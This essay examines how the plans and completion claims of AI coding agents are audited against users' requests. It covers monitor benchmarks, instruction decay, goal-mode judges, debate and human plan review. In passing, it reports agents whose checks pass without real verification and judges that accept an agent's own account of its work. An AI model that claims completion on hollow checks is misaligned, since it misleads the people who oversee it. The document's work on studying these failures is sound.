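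The false alarms didn't damage any of the final programs. In the Linux study, an auditor's false report had led the builder of `grep` to change correct code. Here the builder could dispute a counterexample. In one booking run, it recognized that tests had failed because they ran without their inputs, and it left its program unchanged. Sion and April therefore want whoever decides on a release to see which tests the builder disputes and why, not just an instruction to block it.

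Under the IEEE standard, verifiers test all the tools they share with the developers, except off-the-shelf tools with a long history of use, in case a faulty tool hides errors in the software. In this experiment, the faulty tool instead reported errors that didn't exist. Running one multi-input test on a program known to be correct would have exposed the fault.

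## Checking a plan against the original request

Sion and April's verifier worked directly from the specification. A verifier that checks the work against the agent's own plan will miss any mistakes in the plan, so someone has to compare the plan with the user's request. They can do this before the work begins, while the agent is working, or when it reports that it has finished.

### An audit in five steps

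A person or a model in a fresh context can do this audit, given the request, the plan and the checks.

1. **Keep the request unchanged.** Save the user's exact words, along with any later messages that add to them, in a file that the agent can read but not edit.
2. **List the requirements without looking at the plan.** An auditor who has read the plan will tend to notice the requirements it already covers, much as Rosset and colleagues' early rubrics drifted toward whatever the agent had done. Next to each requirement, copy the words of the request that it comes from. A requirement with no such words is a guess, and the user can confirm it or strike it out.
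3. **Link each requirement to a step and a check.** Then go through the plan in the other direction and mark every step that serves no requirement, such as the music that Anthropic's planner added to the game maker.
4. **Test each check on deliberately wrong work.** Take a copy of the work, break the one thing the check is supposed to protect, and see whether the check fails. If correct work is available, make sure that the check passes it.
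5. **Record every change of wording.** Each entry gives the old words, the new words, who changed them and why. A change from "reports match" to "reports run" is obvious in such a list.

Sion and April's Verification Contract also links requirements to evidence, and does so before any code exists. The audit can start then too, but it has to continue during the work because an agent may reword a step at any time.

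### Six checks pass, four requirements hold

Suppose the company moving its customer records has written a fuller request, with ten requirements. The auditor's table might look like this:

| Requirement | Step in the plan | Check | Deliberate fault | Does the check fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lost records | Import | Compare customer numbers in the exported file and the new database | Delete one customer | Yes |
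| No altered details | Import | Compare every field in the same two places | Change one phone number | Yes |
| App uses the new database | Switch | Read a test record that exists only there | Point the app at the old database | Yes |
| Staff can still log in | Switch | Log in with a test account | Remove that account | Yes |
| Reports match | Run reports | Reports finish without an error | Change a total | No |
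| Only the finance team sees payments | Copy permissions | The permissions file exists | Empty the file | No |
| Keep a backup | Back up | None | | |
| Write instructions for undoing the move | Write instructions | None | | |
| No downtime | None | None | | |
| Deleted customers stay deleted | None | None | | |

Eight requirements are in the plan, six have a check, and four have a check that fails on wrong work. When the agent runs its checks, all six pass, and it can truthfully report a perfect score. But the number of requirements it has shown to hold is

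10 × 8/10 × 6/8 × 4/6 = 4

Each fraction requires a different fix. The first is low because the plan omits requirements, the second because steps have no checks, and the third because checks are weak. Coverage here is 60% regardless of how weak the six checks are.

The other six requirements may well hold too, since the audit shows only that nobody has evidence for them. The evidence for the four covers only the faults the auditor tried. For example, comparing customer numbers reveals a missing customer but may not reveal one who appears twice.

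The percentages also depend on how finely the auditor divides the request. If the auditor treated "no lost records" and "no altered details" as one requirement, the result would be three out of nine instead of four out of ten. Comparing different auditors' tables is therefore safer than comparing their scores.

A plan is a list of things to do, so it can easily leave out a requirement about what must not happen. "No downtime" has no step of its own and doesn't need one, because it limits how the agent carries out all the other steps. But it does need a check, such as a script that sends the app a request every second during the move.

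### Requirements deleted from a document

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether models can notice a missing requirement. They used monitors, which are models that review software work and flag decisions a user should verify. In one part of their benchmark, called SpecGAP, they took 100 software projects with detailed task documents and deleted 484 conditions, about five per project. They made sure that the remaining text didn't reveal the conditions, and they left the code unchanged. In their example, the missing condition is how to score unanswered questions in a test of AI models, a choice that can reverse the models' ranking.

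A monitor receives the shortened document and the code. It has to name each important behavior that the code contains but the document doesn't specify. A full match with a deleted condition counts as 1 and a partial match as 0.5, and the score combines two fractions:

precision = matches ÷ findings reported

recall = matches ÷ conditions deleted

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

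Eight models working from the files scored between 0.12 and 0.49. Sun and colleagues also built a tool that groups related pieces of code and shows them beside the matching passages of the document. Seven of the eight models improved with the tool, and the best, Kimi K3, reached 0.56. These scores probably understate the monitors' performance somewhat. Any large program does things that no document mentions, and a monitor that reports one of them loses precision even if the report is correct.

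The monitors had more trouble recognizing a gap than finding the relevant code. By one of the two judge models' ratings, Kimi K3 with the tool missed or only partly described 258 of the 484 conditions. For 196 of those, the code that implements the condition was already in Kimi K3's context.

In SpecGAP, a condition is missing from a document and nothing in the text marks the gap, but the program still implements the condition, so the code contains evidence of it. When an agent drops "no downtime" from its plan, the gap is also unmarked, but the program will probably lack the requirement too, leaving the user's request as the only trace. Comparing a plan with a ten-sentence request should be easier than searching a whole codebase. However, if the harness has replaced the request with a summary that also omits the requirement, the comparison can't reveal the omission. SpecGAP's low scores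 are a good reason to keep the request's original wording, since models recover a lost requirement poorly even when the finished program contains it.

Another part of the benchmark, SilentSwap, more closely resembles the case of an agent redefining a step. The document stays complete, but the researchers change five behaviors in each of 100 programs. One change replaces a scoring rule that requires an exact match with one that accepts similar meanings. Every program still passes its existing tests.

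To confirm that each change was real, Sun and colleagues wrote a new test for it and ran that test in four situations. The test had to pass on the original program, fail with only that change, pass with only the other four changes, and fail with all five. This is a thorough way to test a check on wrong work, because it shows that the test fails for the intended reason rather than some other fault.

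The best monitor on SilentSwap, GLM-5.3, scored 0.56 from the files and 0.71 with the tool, where 1 means it located all the changed lines exactly. But the monitors had to report exactly five changes, while an auditor of real work doesn't know how many there are, if any.

Sun and colleagues therefore ran a separate test in which half of the cases had nothing to report. It included a third kind of case, taken from real coding sessions in which a user later objected to one of the agent's decisions. The monitor received only the part of the session before the objection. The table shows how often each monitor, using the researchers' tool, raised an alarm when it should have and when it shouldn't have.

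| Monitor | Deleted condition | Changed behavior | Real session |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76% / 22% | 86% / 58% | 94% / 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 84% / 20% | 88% / 22% | 58% / 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 80% / 16% | 76% / 12% | 54% / 16% |

Each percentage comes from only 50 cases. Luna's 94% on real sessions means little, because Luna also raised an alarm in 84% of the sessions that didn't need one.

Even a fairly good monitor would produce many false alarms if missing conditions were rare. If 10 documents in 100 lacked an important condition, Kimi K3 would flag about 8 of those 10 but also 18 of the 90 complete ones, so only about a third of its alarms would be real.

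The construction of SpecGAP also provides some evidence on how well models link requirements to work. Models proposed links between each deleted condition and the code twice, once considering that condition alone and once considering all the conditions together. Human reviewers kept one of the models' versions for 322 of the 484 conditions, and combined or corrected them for the other third. Linking requirements to the steps of a plan may be easier than linking them to finished code, but an auditor who lets a model fill in the table should expect to correct some rows.

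### Instructions that fade during a session

An agent can also lose a requirement that it has read and acknowledged. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) measured this in 4,416 simulated sessions with 12 models. In each session, a model investigates a fault in a web application. Early on, it reads a policy file with eight rules for writing its answers. Three rules require something, such as including the incident number in every response, and the other five forbid something, such as using bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asks for a detailed incident report, and software checks it against all eight rules.

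The table shows the percentage of reports that obeyed a rule in the sessions without added text. Gamage recorded separate results for each rule in only four of the models.

| Model and rule | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3: include incident number | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral Large 3: no bullet points | 73 | 53 | 37 | 33 | 27 | 20 |
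| Qwen 3.5: no bullet points | 60 | 37 | 30 | 27 | 20 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.5: end with a fixed marker | 47 | 23 | 40 | 40 | 43 | 33 |
| Nemotron 120B: no bullet points | 77 | 43 | 43 | 60 | 50 | 63 |
| Gemma 4 31B: no bullet points | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

To find where compliance drops below half, Gamage draws a straight line between the measurements on either side. For Mistral this gives

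10 + (53 − 50) ÷ (53 − 37) × 3 ≈ turn 10.6

Gaming can't explain the decline, because using a bullet point gives the model no advantage. The model often follows one rule while breaking another in the same report, so someone who checks only for the incident number would conclude that it is still following all its instructions.

Gamage's data support a narrower conclusion than the paper's claim that prohibitions fade and requirements last. Most of the decline is in compliance with the rule against bullet points and, in Mistral, the rule against blocks of code, where compliance fell from 100% to 53%. Compliance with the other prohibitions stayed at 87% or above in both Mistral and Qwen. Qwen also broke the requirement to include a marker at the end in more than half of its reports at every depth. Bullet points are a strong habit in incident reports, so a rule may be more likely to fade when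 it conflicts with what the model would otherwise do. All eight rules concern formatting, and Gamage didn't test whether a rule such as "never reveal a password" fades at the same rate.

The cause is uncertain too. Gamage favors the explanation that the accumulating text draws the model's attention away from the policy file. In some sessions the harness added descriptions of 20 cloud tools, about 10,000 tokens, and Qwen then broke the bullet-point rule in at least 87% of reports from turn 5 onward. But a model also imitates its own earlier answers. Each answer that includes the incident number gives the model an example to copy, while an answer that avoids bullet points does not. Once the model uses bullet points, those become examples too.

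In the database request, "no downtime" and "no lost records" are both prohibitions. Gamage recommends repeating such rules during the session, about every 10 turns for Mistral and every 7 for Qwen. The three versions of the experiment differed only in the tools available, so they don't test this remedy. An auditor could also ask the agent for evidence that it complied, such as a log of the app's response time for every second of the move, since a missing log is easy to see. Asking for a log changes the wording of the rule, though, so the original prohibition has to stay on the list next to it.

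Harnesses can lose instructions more abruptly through compaction. When a session fills the context window, many harnesses replace the older text with a summary. Vaughan (2026), in *Goal Mode in Codex CLI*, warns that when OpenAI's coding agent Codex compacts in the middle of a turn, it can lose the instructions for pursuing a goal and auditing the result, and so close the goal too early. Again, the cause is missing instructions rather than gaming by the agent.

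### Reviewing a plan before the work starts

A plan is easiest to correct before anyone has acted on it. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025) measured how many errors a second model finds at that stage. They used 100 episodes from a dataset of simulated household tasks, such as making a sandwich or setting a table. The plans were sequences of actions that people had carried out, including their mistakes. A judge model reads the goal and the sequence, marks actions to remove, and points out missing ones. A planner model then makes the changes, and the process repeats until the judge finds no more errors or five rounds have passed.

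| Judge | Errors found, one pass | Objections that were right | Errors found, repeated review | Objections that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT o4-mini | 80% | 93% | 85–90% | 80–91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% | 62–68% | 98–100% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 90% | 84–89% | 96–99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 74% | 85% | 75–81% | 89–93% |
| Fixed rules, no model | 22% | 71% | | |

The ranges cover four planners. A single review missed between a fifth and a third of the errors. Repeating the review helped Gemini most and didn't help DeepSeek, which rarely raised unjustified objections but missed about a third of the errors. Hariharan and colleagues report that up to 90% of errors were found and up to 100% of objections were correct, but no pair of models achieved both. For the pair that found 90% of errors, 80% of objections were correct.

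After three rounds, the judge found nothing more to change in 96.5% of the sequences, though these could still contain errors it missed.

The result applies only partly to agents' plans. Many of the errors were visible in the sequence itself, such as switching off a microwave that nobody had switched on, so a judge could find them without knowing much about the goal. Others could be found only by comparing the sequence with the goal, as when someone sliced the bread but never assembled the sandwich. The error rates combine both kinds, so they don't show how often a judge notices that a plan has omitted something. The goals were also very short, and a judge who notices an omission when the goal is short may still overlook one requirement out of ten.

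*Meta-Agent* (Xu and Tai, 2026) describes a system that checks its design before using it. A planner divides a task among specialized agents and writes a specification for each, with the inputs, the outputs and the criteria for judging them. Another model writes the agents' instructions, and a verifier simulates each agent on sample inputs to see whether it meets its specification. If it doesn't, the system repairs the stage that caused the failure, which can mean revising the plan. The system runs further checks while the agents work.

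Xu and Tai removed one component at a time and measured the effect on DROP, a reading test that requires some arithmetic. The full system scored 82.7. It scored 79.2 without planning and 75.6 without verification, the largest loss from removing any component. Each score comes from a single run. Xu and Tai give no error rate for the review itself, so it's unclear how many bad plans it catches or how many good ones it rejects.

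The verifier checks each agent against the planner's specification, so it can miss the planner's misreading of the task. In Xu and Tai's programming example, the task is to check whether two numbers are closer than a threshold, and an agent might write "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". Their system can trace this error to the agent that analyzed the task without mentioning the distinction. The agent writing the code must also copy the original description word for word, so later agents can still compare the code with it.

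A review can also look for choices that the request leaves open. Sun and colleagues added such reviews to Codex and tried them on five research tasks based on real problems, running each task once with the reviews and once without. In one task, Codex had to choose the best setting for a classifier, and the plan mentioned both accuracy and recall without prioritizing either. One setting had 70% accuracy and 100% recall, and the other had 80% accuracy and 33% recall. Without the review, Codex chose accuracy and explained this afterwards. With the review, Codex asked the user first, and the user chose accuracy. Both runs could have delivered the same setting, but the user decided what "best" meant only in the run with the review. Sun and colleagues selected the five cases to show what the reviews can do, so the results don't show how often the reviews would fail.

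### Completion audits in products

Several coding agents now have a feature that keeps them working until the agent or another model judges the task complete. OpenAI calls this feature goal mode in Codex. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, Codex uses the text of the goal both as its first prompt and as its criterion for deciding whether it has finished.

Willison notes that the feature works mainly through two prompts that the program adds at the end of a turn. 60ke's analysis of the source code, *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, describes how the model receives one of them as a hidden user message whenever a turn ends with the goal still open. Other coding tools have copied this prompt. In the copies, the model must restate the objective as a set of deliverables, then link every explicit requirement, named file and test to concrete evidence before it closes the goal.

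Codex's audit checks the work against the goal rather than the plan. This is the right approach because a requirement missing from the plan is still in the goal. But the agent that did the work also writes the audit's checklist and judges the result. The goal also isn't always the user's own request. When a goal is hard to define, OpenAI suggests asking Codex to interview the user and draft one. Anything the draft leaves out is then missing from the audit too.

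OpenAI advises users to name one objective and one stopping condition, and to specify what Codex shouldn't change. Trail of Bits' *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) gives a reason for the single objective. When the security company asked Codex to search the compression library zlib for bugs, Codex kept returning to the parts of the code it had found first. When the company added a demand for broad coverage, Codex pursued coverage instead. Whenever a goal contained both aims, Codex did one far better than the other. Both aims were in the text that Codex was supposed to audit itself against, so including a requirement in the goal doesn't guarantee that the agent will put much effort into it.

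Hermes Agent, made by Nous Research, uses a separate model call to reach the verdict, by default with the same model that does the work. Nous Research's *Persistent Goals (/goal)* describes an optional "completion contract" with five fields: the outcome, the evidence that proves it, what must not change, which files the agent may touch, and when it should stop and ask. The user can write the contract or have a model draft it from a one-line goal. Hermes shows the user the draft but starts the first turn of work at the same time, so the user can correct it only after the agent has begun.

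The contract's fields aren't all enforced equally. In Nous Research's example, an agent replaces the way a service handles logins. The contract's evidence of completion is that the tests in one folder pass, and a separate field requires the format of the login response to stay the same. The judge may declare the goal complete only if it has concrete evidence that those tests passed, but the contract names no evidence for the response format. If none of the tests checks the format, the agent can change it and still pass every check, as with the requirements in the database table that have a step but no check.

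Hermes's judge also receives very little information: the goal, roughly the last 4,000 characters of the agent's latest reply, and a list of programs the agent has left running. It can't open files. In a demonstration, an agent creates four files containing the numbers 1 to 4, and the judge confirms that all four have the right contents based on the agent's own account of what it wrote.

For firmer evidence, the user can add a "quality gate", a command that must finish without an error before the judge is consulted. The agent can't get past a gate with a persuasive argument, but a gate detects only the problems its command tests for.

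OpenHands, the harness that Hamdi and colleagues used, has a similar command. According to OpenHands, a second model checks the record of the run for file contents, command output and test results that prove the objective is complete.

| Product | What the audit compares the work with | What the judge can see | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | The text of the goal | The current state of the project | The agent that did the work |
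| Hermes Agent | The goal and any contract | The end of the agent's last reply | A separate call, by default to the same model |
| OpenHands | The objective | The record of the run | A second model |

All three check the finished work against the goal instead of the plan. Whether this also checks it against the original request depends on who wrote the goal. Nous Research warns that its judge can mark a goal as met too early or too late, but doesn't say how often.

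Crosley, who runs coding agents with a team of reviewing agents, argues in *The Check Becomes the Spec* that completion contracts stop an agent from merely asserting that it has finished, but miss whatever its checks miss. Crosley recommends confirming that each check can fail. None of the three products is described as doing this automatically. In another of Sun and colleagues' cases, Codex had to verify a connection to an outside service, and all four of its checks passed because the program had reused a stored response without making any live request. Rerunning the checks with the network disconnected would have exposed this in a minute.

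### When every step is right and the result is wrong

Auditing a plan one step at a time can miss errors that fall between steps, because the audit uses the step boundaries chosen by whoever wrote the plan. Suppose an agent exports the customer records at nine o'clock, finishes importing them into a new database at eleven, and then switches the application to that database. It checks that the exported file matches the old database as it was at nine, that the new database matches the file, and that the application reads from the new database. All three checks pass, and each would have failed on deliberately wrong work. But a customer who registered at ten is only in the old database, so the application has no record of them after the switch.

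The first row of the auditor's table therefore overstated what the check covered. The check on "no lost records" compared the new database with the exported file, and it caught a missing customer when the auditor tested it. But the requirement covers everyone who was a customer at the moment of the switch, including anyone missing from the exported file. No step is faulty, so adding reviewers for each step wouldn't help.

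Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a harder version of this problem in 2020, while studying debate as a way to supervise AI systems. In a debate, two systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who couldn't settle the question alone. One supports its answer by breaking it into smaller claims. The other picks the claim it thinks is wrong, and they break that claim down in the same way until they reach one simple enough for the judge to check. This works only if the opponent can find the wrong claim. Barnes and Christiano realized that a dishonest debater can build an "obfuscated argument", which contains an error, though neither debater knows where it is.

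If one claim out of 100 is wrong and they all look equally plausible, an opponent who has to pick one will choose a sound claim 99 times out of 100, so it can lose even when it is certain that the conclusion is false. The judge can't accept "there must be a mistake somewhere", because a dishonest opponent could say the same about any long, correct argument.

Plans resemble obfuscated arguments in that whoever divides up the problem can, even unintentionally, put the error where checking each piece separately won't find it. But an auditor of a plan is otherwise much better off. The company can compare the two databases at the moment of the switch, while people use debate for questions that have no such test. The missing customer is also easy to find for anyone who asks what happens between nine and eleven, whereas the error in a truly obfuscated argument is too hard to find even for an opponent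 who knows it exists.

Research tasks lie in between, because their conclusions often can't be tested directly. In one of Sun and colleagues' cases, Codex compared several versions of a classifier on 120 validation examples. The original got 86 right. A version trained on 80 extra examples got 90, and Codex recommended it. The training had run properly and the scores were correct, but 8 of the extra examples were altered copies of validation examples, so the comparison was unfair. Codex found this only with the added review, when it traced where the examples had come from, and it then kept the original. An auditor can catch such an error by following the data from one step to the next, but not by approving each step separately.

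In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as a reply to the problem in debates. The prover breaks its answer into smaller claims. The estimator gives each claim a probability instead of having to find the wrong one, and the prover must pick one claim and argue that its estimate is too high or too low. The researchers prove that an honest debater can win this game with about as much computation as its opponent. Their proof requires a condition they call stability, which means that the conclusion must not depend on very small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims.

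Most plans fail that condition, because every step has to succeed. If a plan has 100 independent steps and each has a 99% chance of being right, the whole plan is right with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

At 99.9% per step, the figure is 90%. A reviewer can hardly tell 99% from 99.9% by reading a step, yet that difference decides whether the plan will probably work. The proof gives little direct help to someone auditing a plan like this, but it is a reason to ask how sure the agent is of each step and to be suspicious of a plan that needs near certainty throughout. The company can make its plan less fragile by blocking new registrations just before the switch, comparing the old and new databases, and copying over whatever is missing. The move then no longer depends on every earlier step having been right.

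## People as authors and approvers of plans

An audit that compares a plan with the request can't find a requirement the user never wrote down, so only someone who knows what the work is for can add it.

People can write the plan and checks themselves and leave only the work to the agent, edit a draft the agent wrote, or just approve or reject that draft. Approval or rejection is the minimum that Sion and April's Verification Contract requires. Writing takes the most effort, but it forces the writer to decide each point. Someone who only approves a plan can accept a decision the agent made without noticing it.

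### Following "no downtime" through Spec Kit

In spec-driven development, an agent builds code from a specification written beforehand. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found specification files in about 73,000 public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, nearly all of them added since 2025. GitHub makes Spec Kit, one of the most widely used tools for this approach.

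GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) describes the basic routine. The person writes a short prompt about what to build and why, and the agent expands it into a full specification. The person then gives some technical direction, and the agent writes a technical plan. The agent then turns both documents into a list of tasks and carries them out. According to the tool's documentation, GitHub's *Spec Kit*, each phase produces a file that the next phase uses. The command list in GitHub's *spec kit* also includes a command for setting the project's principles and two optional checks, one for vague points and one for consistency and coverage.

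Suppose the company with the customer records builds its migration software this way, and "no downtime" goes missing.

| Stage | What the person supplies | What the person sees | How the gap could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Standing rules for the project | A file of rules | A rule against taking the application offline would cover every feature |
| Specification | A short prompt | A full specification | The prompt mentions downtime and the specification doesn't |
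| Clarification (optional) | Answers | Questions about vague points | The agent asks whether customers must be able to log in during the move |
| Plan | Technical direction | A technical design | The design stops the application during the switch |
| Tasks | Nothing new | A list of tasks | No task measures whether the application stays online |
| Analysis (optional) | Nothing new | A report on consistency and coverage | Only if the specification includes the requirement |
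| Implementation | Nothing new | Working software | The application goes offline in a trial run |

The specification is the best place to catch the omission, because the person can still compare it with the prompt. Each later document builds on the earlier ones, so if the specification leaves out downtime, the plan and the tasks probably will too, and an analysis comparing the three will show no inconsistency. A reader of the plan would then have to infer from a technical detail, such as a line about stopping a server, that customers would lose access.

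Comparing the specification with the prompt doesn't help if the prompt never mentioned the requirement. Until a question or a sentence in the draft brings it to mind, the company may not think to write that deleted customers must stay deleted. Some practitioners told Agarwal and colleagues that reading an agent's draft showed them what they hadn't yet decided.

A specification can fill every section of its template and still leave assumptions unstated, as Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*. They scored the specifications of 114 open-source projects and interviewed 15 practitioners. One practitioner's team writes "must" in its instructions because an agent may treat "should" as optional.

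### How much of the draft people read

Spec Kit lets people edit as much as they like, so how much they contribute depends on their habits. Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built tools of this kind, and analyzed Reddit posts and 266 active projects. Agents wrote most of the first drafts. Most of those who used the tools but hadn't built one read only parts of the specifications or had another agent review them. Those who read them in full typically worked in organizations where several people reviewed specifications together.

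The project records also show little human review. Of the specification files, 98.3% had only one author each across all recorded changes, and bots wrote 68.5% of the comments on specific lines. These records can't show who read a file without commenting.

Reading only part of a specification can be sensible. The problem statement, the main decisions and the acceptance criteria (the conditions that the finished software must meet) express what the person wants, and much of the rest is background for the agent. But a reader who goes straight to the acceptance criteria will check those listed and may not ask whether any are missing. The important parts can also be hard to pick out. A language model classified 77.6% of the specifications in the sample as containing details of how to build the software, even though GitHub tells users to keep technical details out of the first prompt.

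It isn't clear how much the extra documents improve the software. One team on Reddit reported that spec-driven runs used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long, but it couldn't prove the code was better. Claudino and colleagues found that bug fixes made up 11.8% of the changes in the best-specified third of projects and 20.4% in the worst-specified third. But the better-specified projects also had a median of 12.5 contributors, compared with 3, so they may simply have been better run.

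### When people could edit the plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) compared people who could edit an agent's plan with people who had to take it as it was. No group wrote a plan from scratch. The study analyzed results from 248 people recruited online, who each handled six everyday requests in a simulation with an agent running GPT-3.5-turbo.

About half of the participants could rewrite, add, delete or split steps in the plan. The researchers also varied whether the agent carried out the plan by itself or proposed each action for the person to approve, correct or replace. This gave four groups of 60 to 64 people. The table shows how often each group got a correct result.

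| Request | Fault in the agent's plan | Agent alone | Person edits plan | Person supervises actions | Person does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency trades | Both trades in one step | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Repay a credit card | No step to look up the card | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | An unnecessary last step | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set and change alarms | None | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
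| Book two flights | None | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | None | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Editing the plan clearly helped with only one request, which called for two currency trades. The agent performed one action for each main step, so a plan with both trades in one step produced only the first trade. Participants could fix this by splitting the step, and the tutorial had explained the rule, but few got the agent to make both trades.

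People also damaged sound plans by editing them. Their edits significantly lowered the success rate on the alarm request and slightly lowered the average quality of the plans across all six requests. On the trip to Japan, the plan was sound but the agent chose the wrong itinerary, so supervising its actions helped where approving or editing the plan could not.

Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. Those who couldn't edit the plans trusted faulty ones about as often as sound ones. Depending on the request and the group, between 79% and 97% trusted the faulty plans, and between 81% and 97% trusted the sound ones. He and colleagues counted trust as justified only if the plan had the top quality rating, and distrust as justified for any other plan. By that measure, about half of the judgments in every group were justified, whether or not people could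 edit.

That measure is somewhat harsh. The credit card plan counted as faulty, but the agent working alone still got the right result 78% of the time, so trusting the plan wasn't foolish. The currency trades are better evidence of misplaced trust, because the unedited plan never worked, yet 80% to 89% of the people who had to accept it trusted it.

Editing the plans made the work more demanding and frustrating, and it left people less confident in them. One participant said, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

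The experiment probably understates how carefully people read when they have something to lose. The participants handled somebody else's request with imaginary money and earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. The model used in the experiment is also several generations old. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but a mistake in an otherwise excellent plan may be harder to spot.

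### Do people notice what is missing?

No experiment from 2026 appears to have measured directly how often people notice a requirement missing from a model's plan. Agarwal and colleagues suggest a related study that would compare acceptance criteria people wrote, criteria people reviewed and criteria nobody reviewed, by counting the defects the resulting tests miss.

In Plan-Then-Execute, people seemed to find it easier to react to what was in a plan than to think of what was missing. Across all six requests, participants deleted steps 394 times and added them 183 times, though only the TV repair plan needed a deletion. The credit card plan lacked a step to find the full card number. Participants could add one, but plans for that request scored an average of 3.0 out of 5 without editing and 2.9 with it, so most participants probably didn't. That step was technical, though, and people might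 more readily notice the absence of something they had asked for.

The currency plan mentioned both trades, so a reader checking it against the request would have found nothing missing, but the agent made only one. Before it acted, 11% of the people who had to accept the plan in one group and 20% in the other distrusted the plan. Afterwards, 48% and 44% distrusted the outcome. Some may have had other reasons, but the increase suggests that people notice an omission more readily in a result than in a plan. More than half still trusted the result.

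With real money, that would be too late. He and colleagues suggest having the agent run the whole plan in simulation first, so people can see the outcome before deciding whether to step in. The company could do the same by moving a copy of its database and trying to log in during the switch.

Researchers could directly test how often people notice omissions by asking them to describe a job of their own, then deleting one requirement from the agent's plan for it. They would need to leave some plans complete to measure how often people object when nothing is missing. Sun and colleagues have already tested models similarly by deleting conditions from project documents.

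### Who decides on the tests

Developers agree more about who should set the standard than about who should check the work against it. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, surveyed 242 people in software development in August and September 2026, about half of them in senior roles. Of these, 171 used coding agents at least monthly and 69 did not. Respondents chose who should do each of 19 jobs. Each cell below gives the percentages who chose mainly or only the person, both about equally, and mainly or only the agent.

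| Job | Agent users: person / both / agent | Non-users: person / both / agent |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what a task must achieve | 83 / 9 / 8 | 95 / 0 / 5 |
| Define what counts as evidence that it works | 73 / 16 / 11 | 89 / 5 / 6 |
| Develop and criticize the specification or plan | 54 / 31 / 15 | 72 / 22 / 6 |
| Split the work into pieces a person can review | 27 / 30 / 43 | 55 / 31 / 14 |
| Write the code and check it with tests | 15 / 19 / 66 | 59 / 20 / 21 |
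| Review a change for gaps and risks | 36 / 28 / 36 | 51 / 31 / 18 |
| Decide that a change is ready to release | 86 / 8 / 6 | 96 / 1 / 3 |

Most agent users would decide for themselves what counts as evidence and hand over the testing. The survey grouped writing code with checking it, so it doesn't show separately who should write the tests. In practice, nearly everyone Agarwal and colleagues interviewed relied on tests that agents had written, and only some also reviewed the code by hand. If a person requires tests but never reads them, the agent chooses what the tests check.

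Users disagree most about reviewing changes and splitting up the work. In blog posts from 2025 that Ververs and colleagues analyzed, experienced early adopters treated splitting as a job for people. A year later, more users would give that job to the agent than to a person. If the work is split badly, an error between two pieces can go unnoticed, as with the customer who registered during the database move.

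These are opinions about who should do what. The researchers also recruited respondents through personal contacts and LinkedIn groups, and most who named a country worked in Germany, so the exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight.

In their blog posts, Simon Willison and Peter Steinberger both describe deciding for themselves that a change needs tests, then having the agent write them. Willison also wants each test to fail if somebody undoes the change, which is a simple way to confirm that the test can catch at least some faults.

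Programmers disagree about how good agents' tests are. Mitchell Hashimoto calls agents great at generating tests. Armin Ronacher thinks they write bad tests but found them very good at setting up the systems that run them. Steinberger also considers the tests generally poor, but he asks for them after almost every change because the model often finds a bug while writing them. He does this in the same conversation as the code, whereas Konstantinou and colleagues found that tests from a new session with only the task description caught more faults. Both can be right, since a test from the original conversation may still expose a bug that nobody would otherwise have looked for. These programmers were describing models that are now at least about a year old.

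### What people should be asked

People have information that no agent can find in the request, and they bear the consequences if the work is wrong. Nearly all of Ververs and colleagues' respondents held developers accountable for their agents' mistakes. Even a little of this information can make a large difference. In Asgari and colleagues' experiments, "pass" or "fail" labels on 36 reports were enough to correct a rubric that the model couldn't fix by reviewing it alone.

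People have limited attention for checking agents' work. One survey respondent found reading and judging an agent's work so boring that "I just sign a contract where the machine says it works." In *Beyond Code Generation*, a review of other research, Bhati (2026) argues that making people read every line limits output to what they can review, and that risky changes should get more scrutiny than safe ones.

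People might stay more alert if they had to do something before approving a plan. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less blindly on AI when they had to act before accepting its output. The chance to edit didn't improve participants' judgment in Plan-Then-Execute, but they could leave a plan untouched. Listing the requirements before opening the plan, as in the audit, is harder to do without thinking.

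People may also lack the expertise to write good checks. An accountant knows which totals in a report must match but may not know how to test for downtime. Professional testers can miss a lot too, and in one study people's test suites caught fewer seeded faults than Claude's did. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend that people write or approve the acceptance criteria, and that tools turn these into tests and show people any later change to the criteria. Their evidence for this is thin. Most of the practitioners who set or checked the criteria, or reviewed the agent's tests, didn't mention verification as a difficulty, which could mean either that the software was sound or that they hadn't found its faults.

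A person has much less to read if the agent asks only about requirements that are ambiguous or costly. One of the survey's respondents wanted this, with the agent presenting its evidence, assumptions and a few important decisions at set points. But the agent then chooses which decisions reach the person. Claudino and colleagues cite research in which agents struggled to recognize that information was missing, and a practitioner told them that the agent is "making a decision even if I don't." None of the agents in Sion and April's experiment asked what an administrator may read, though a company would want to decide that itself.

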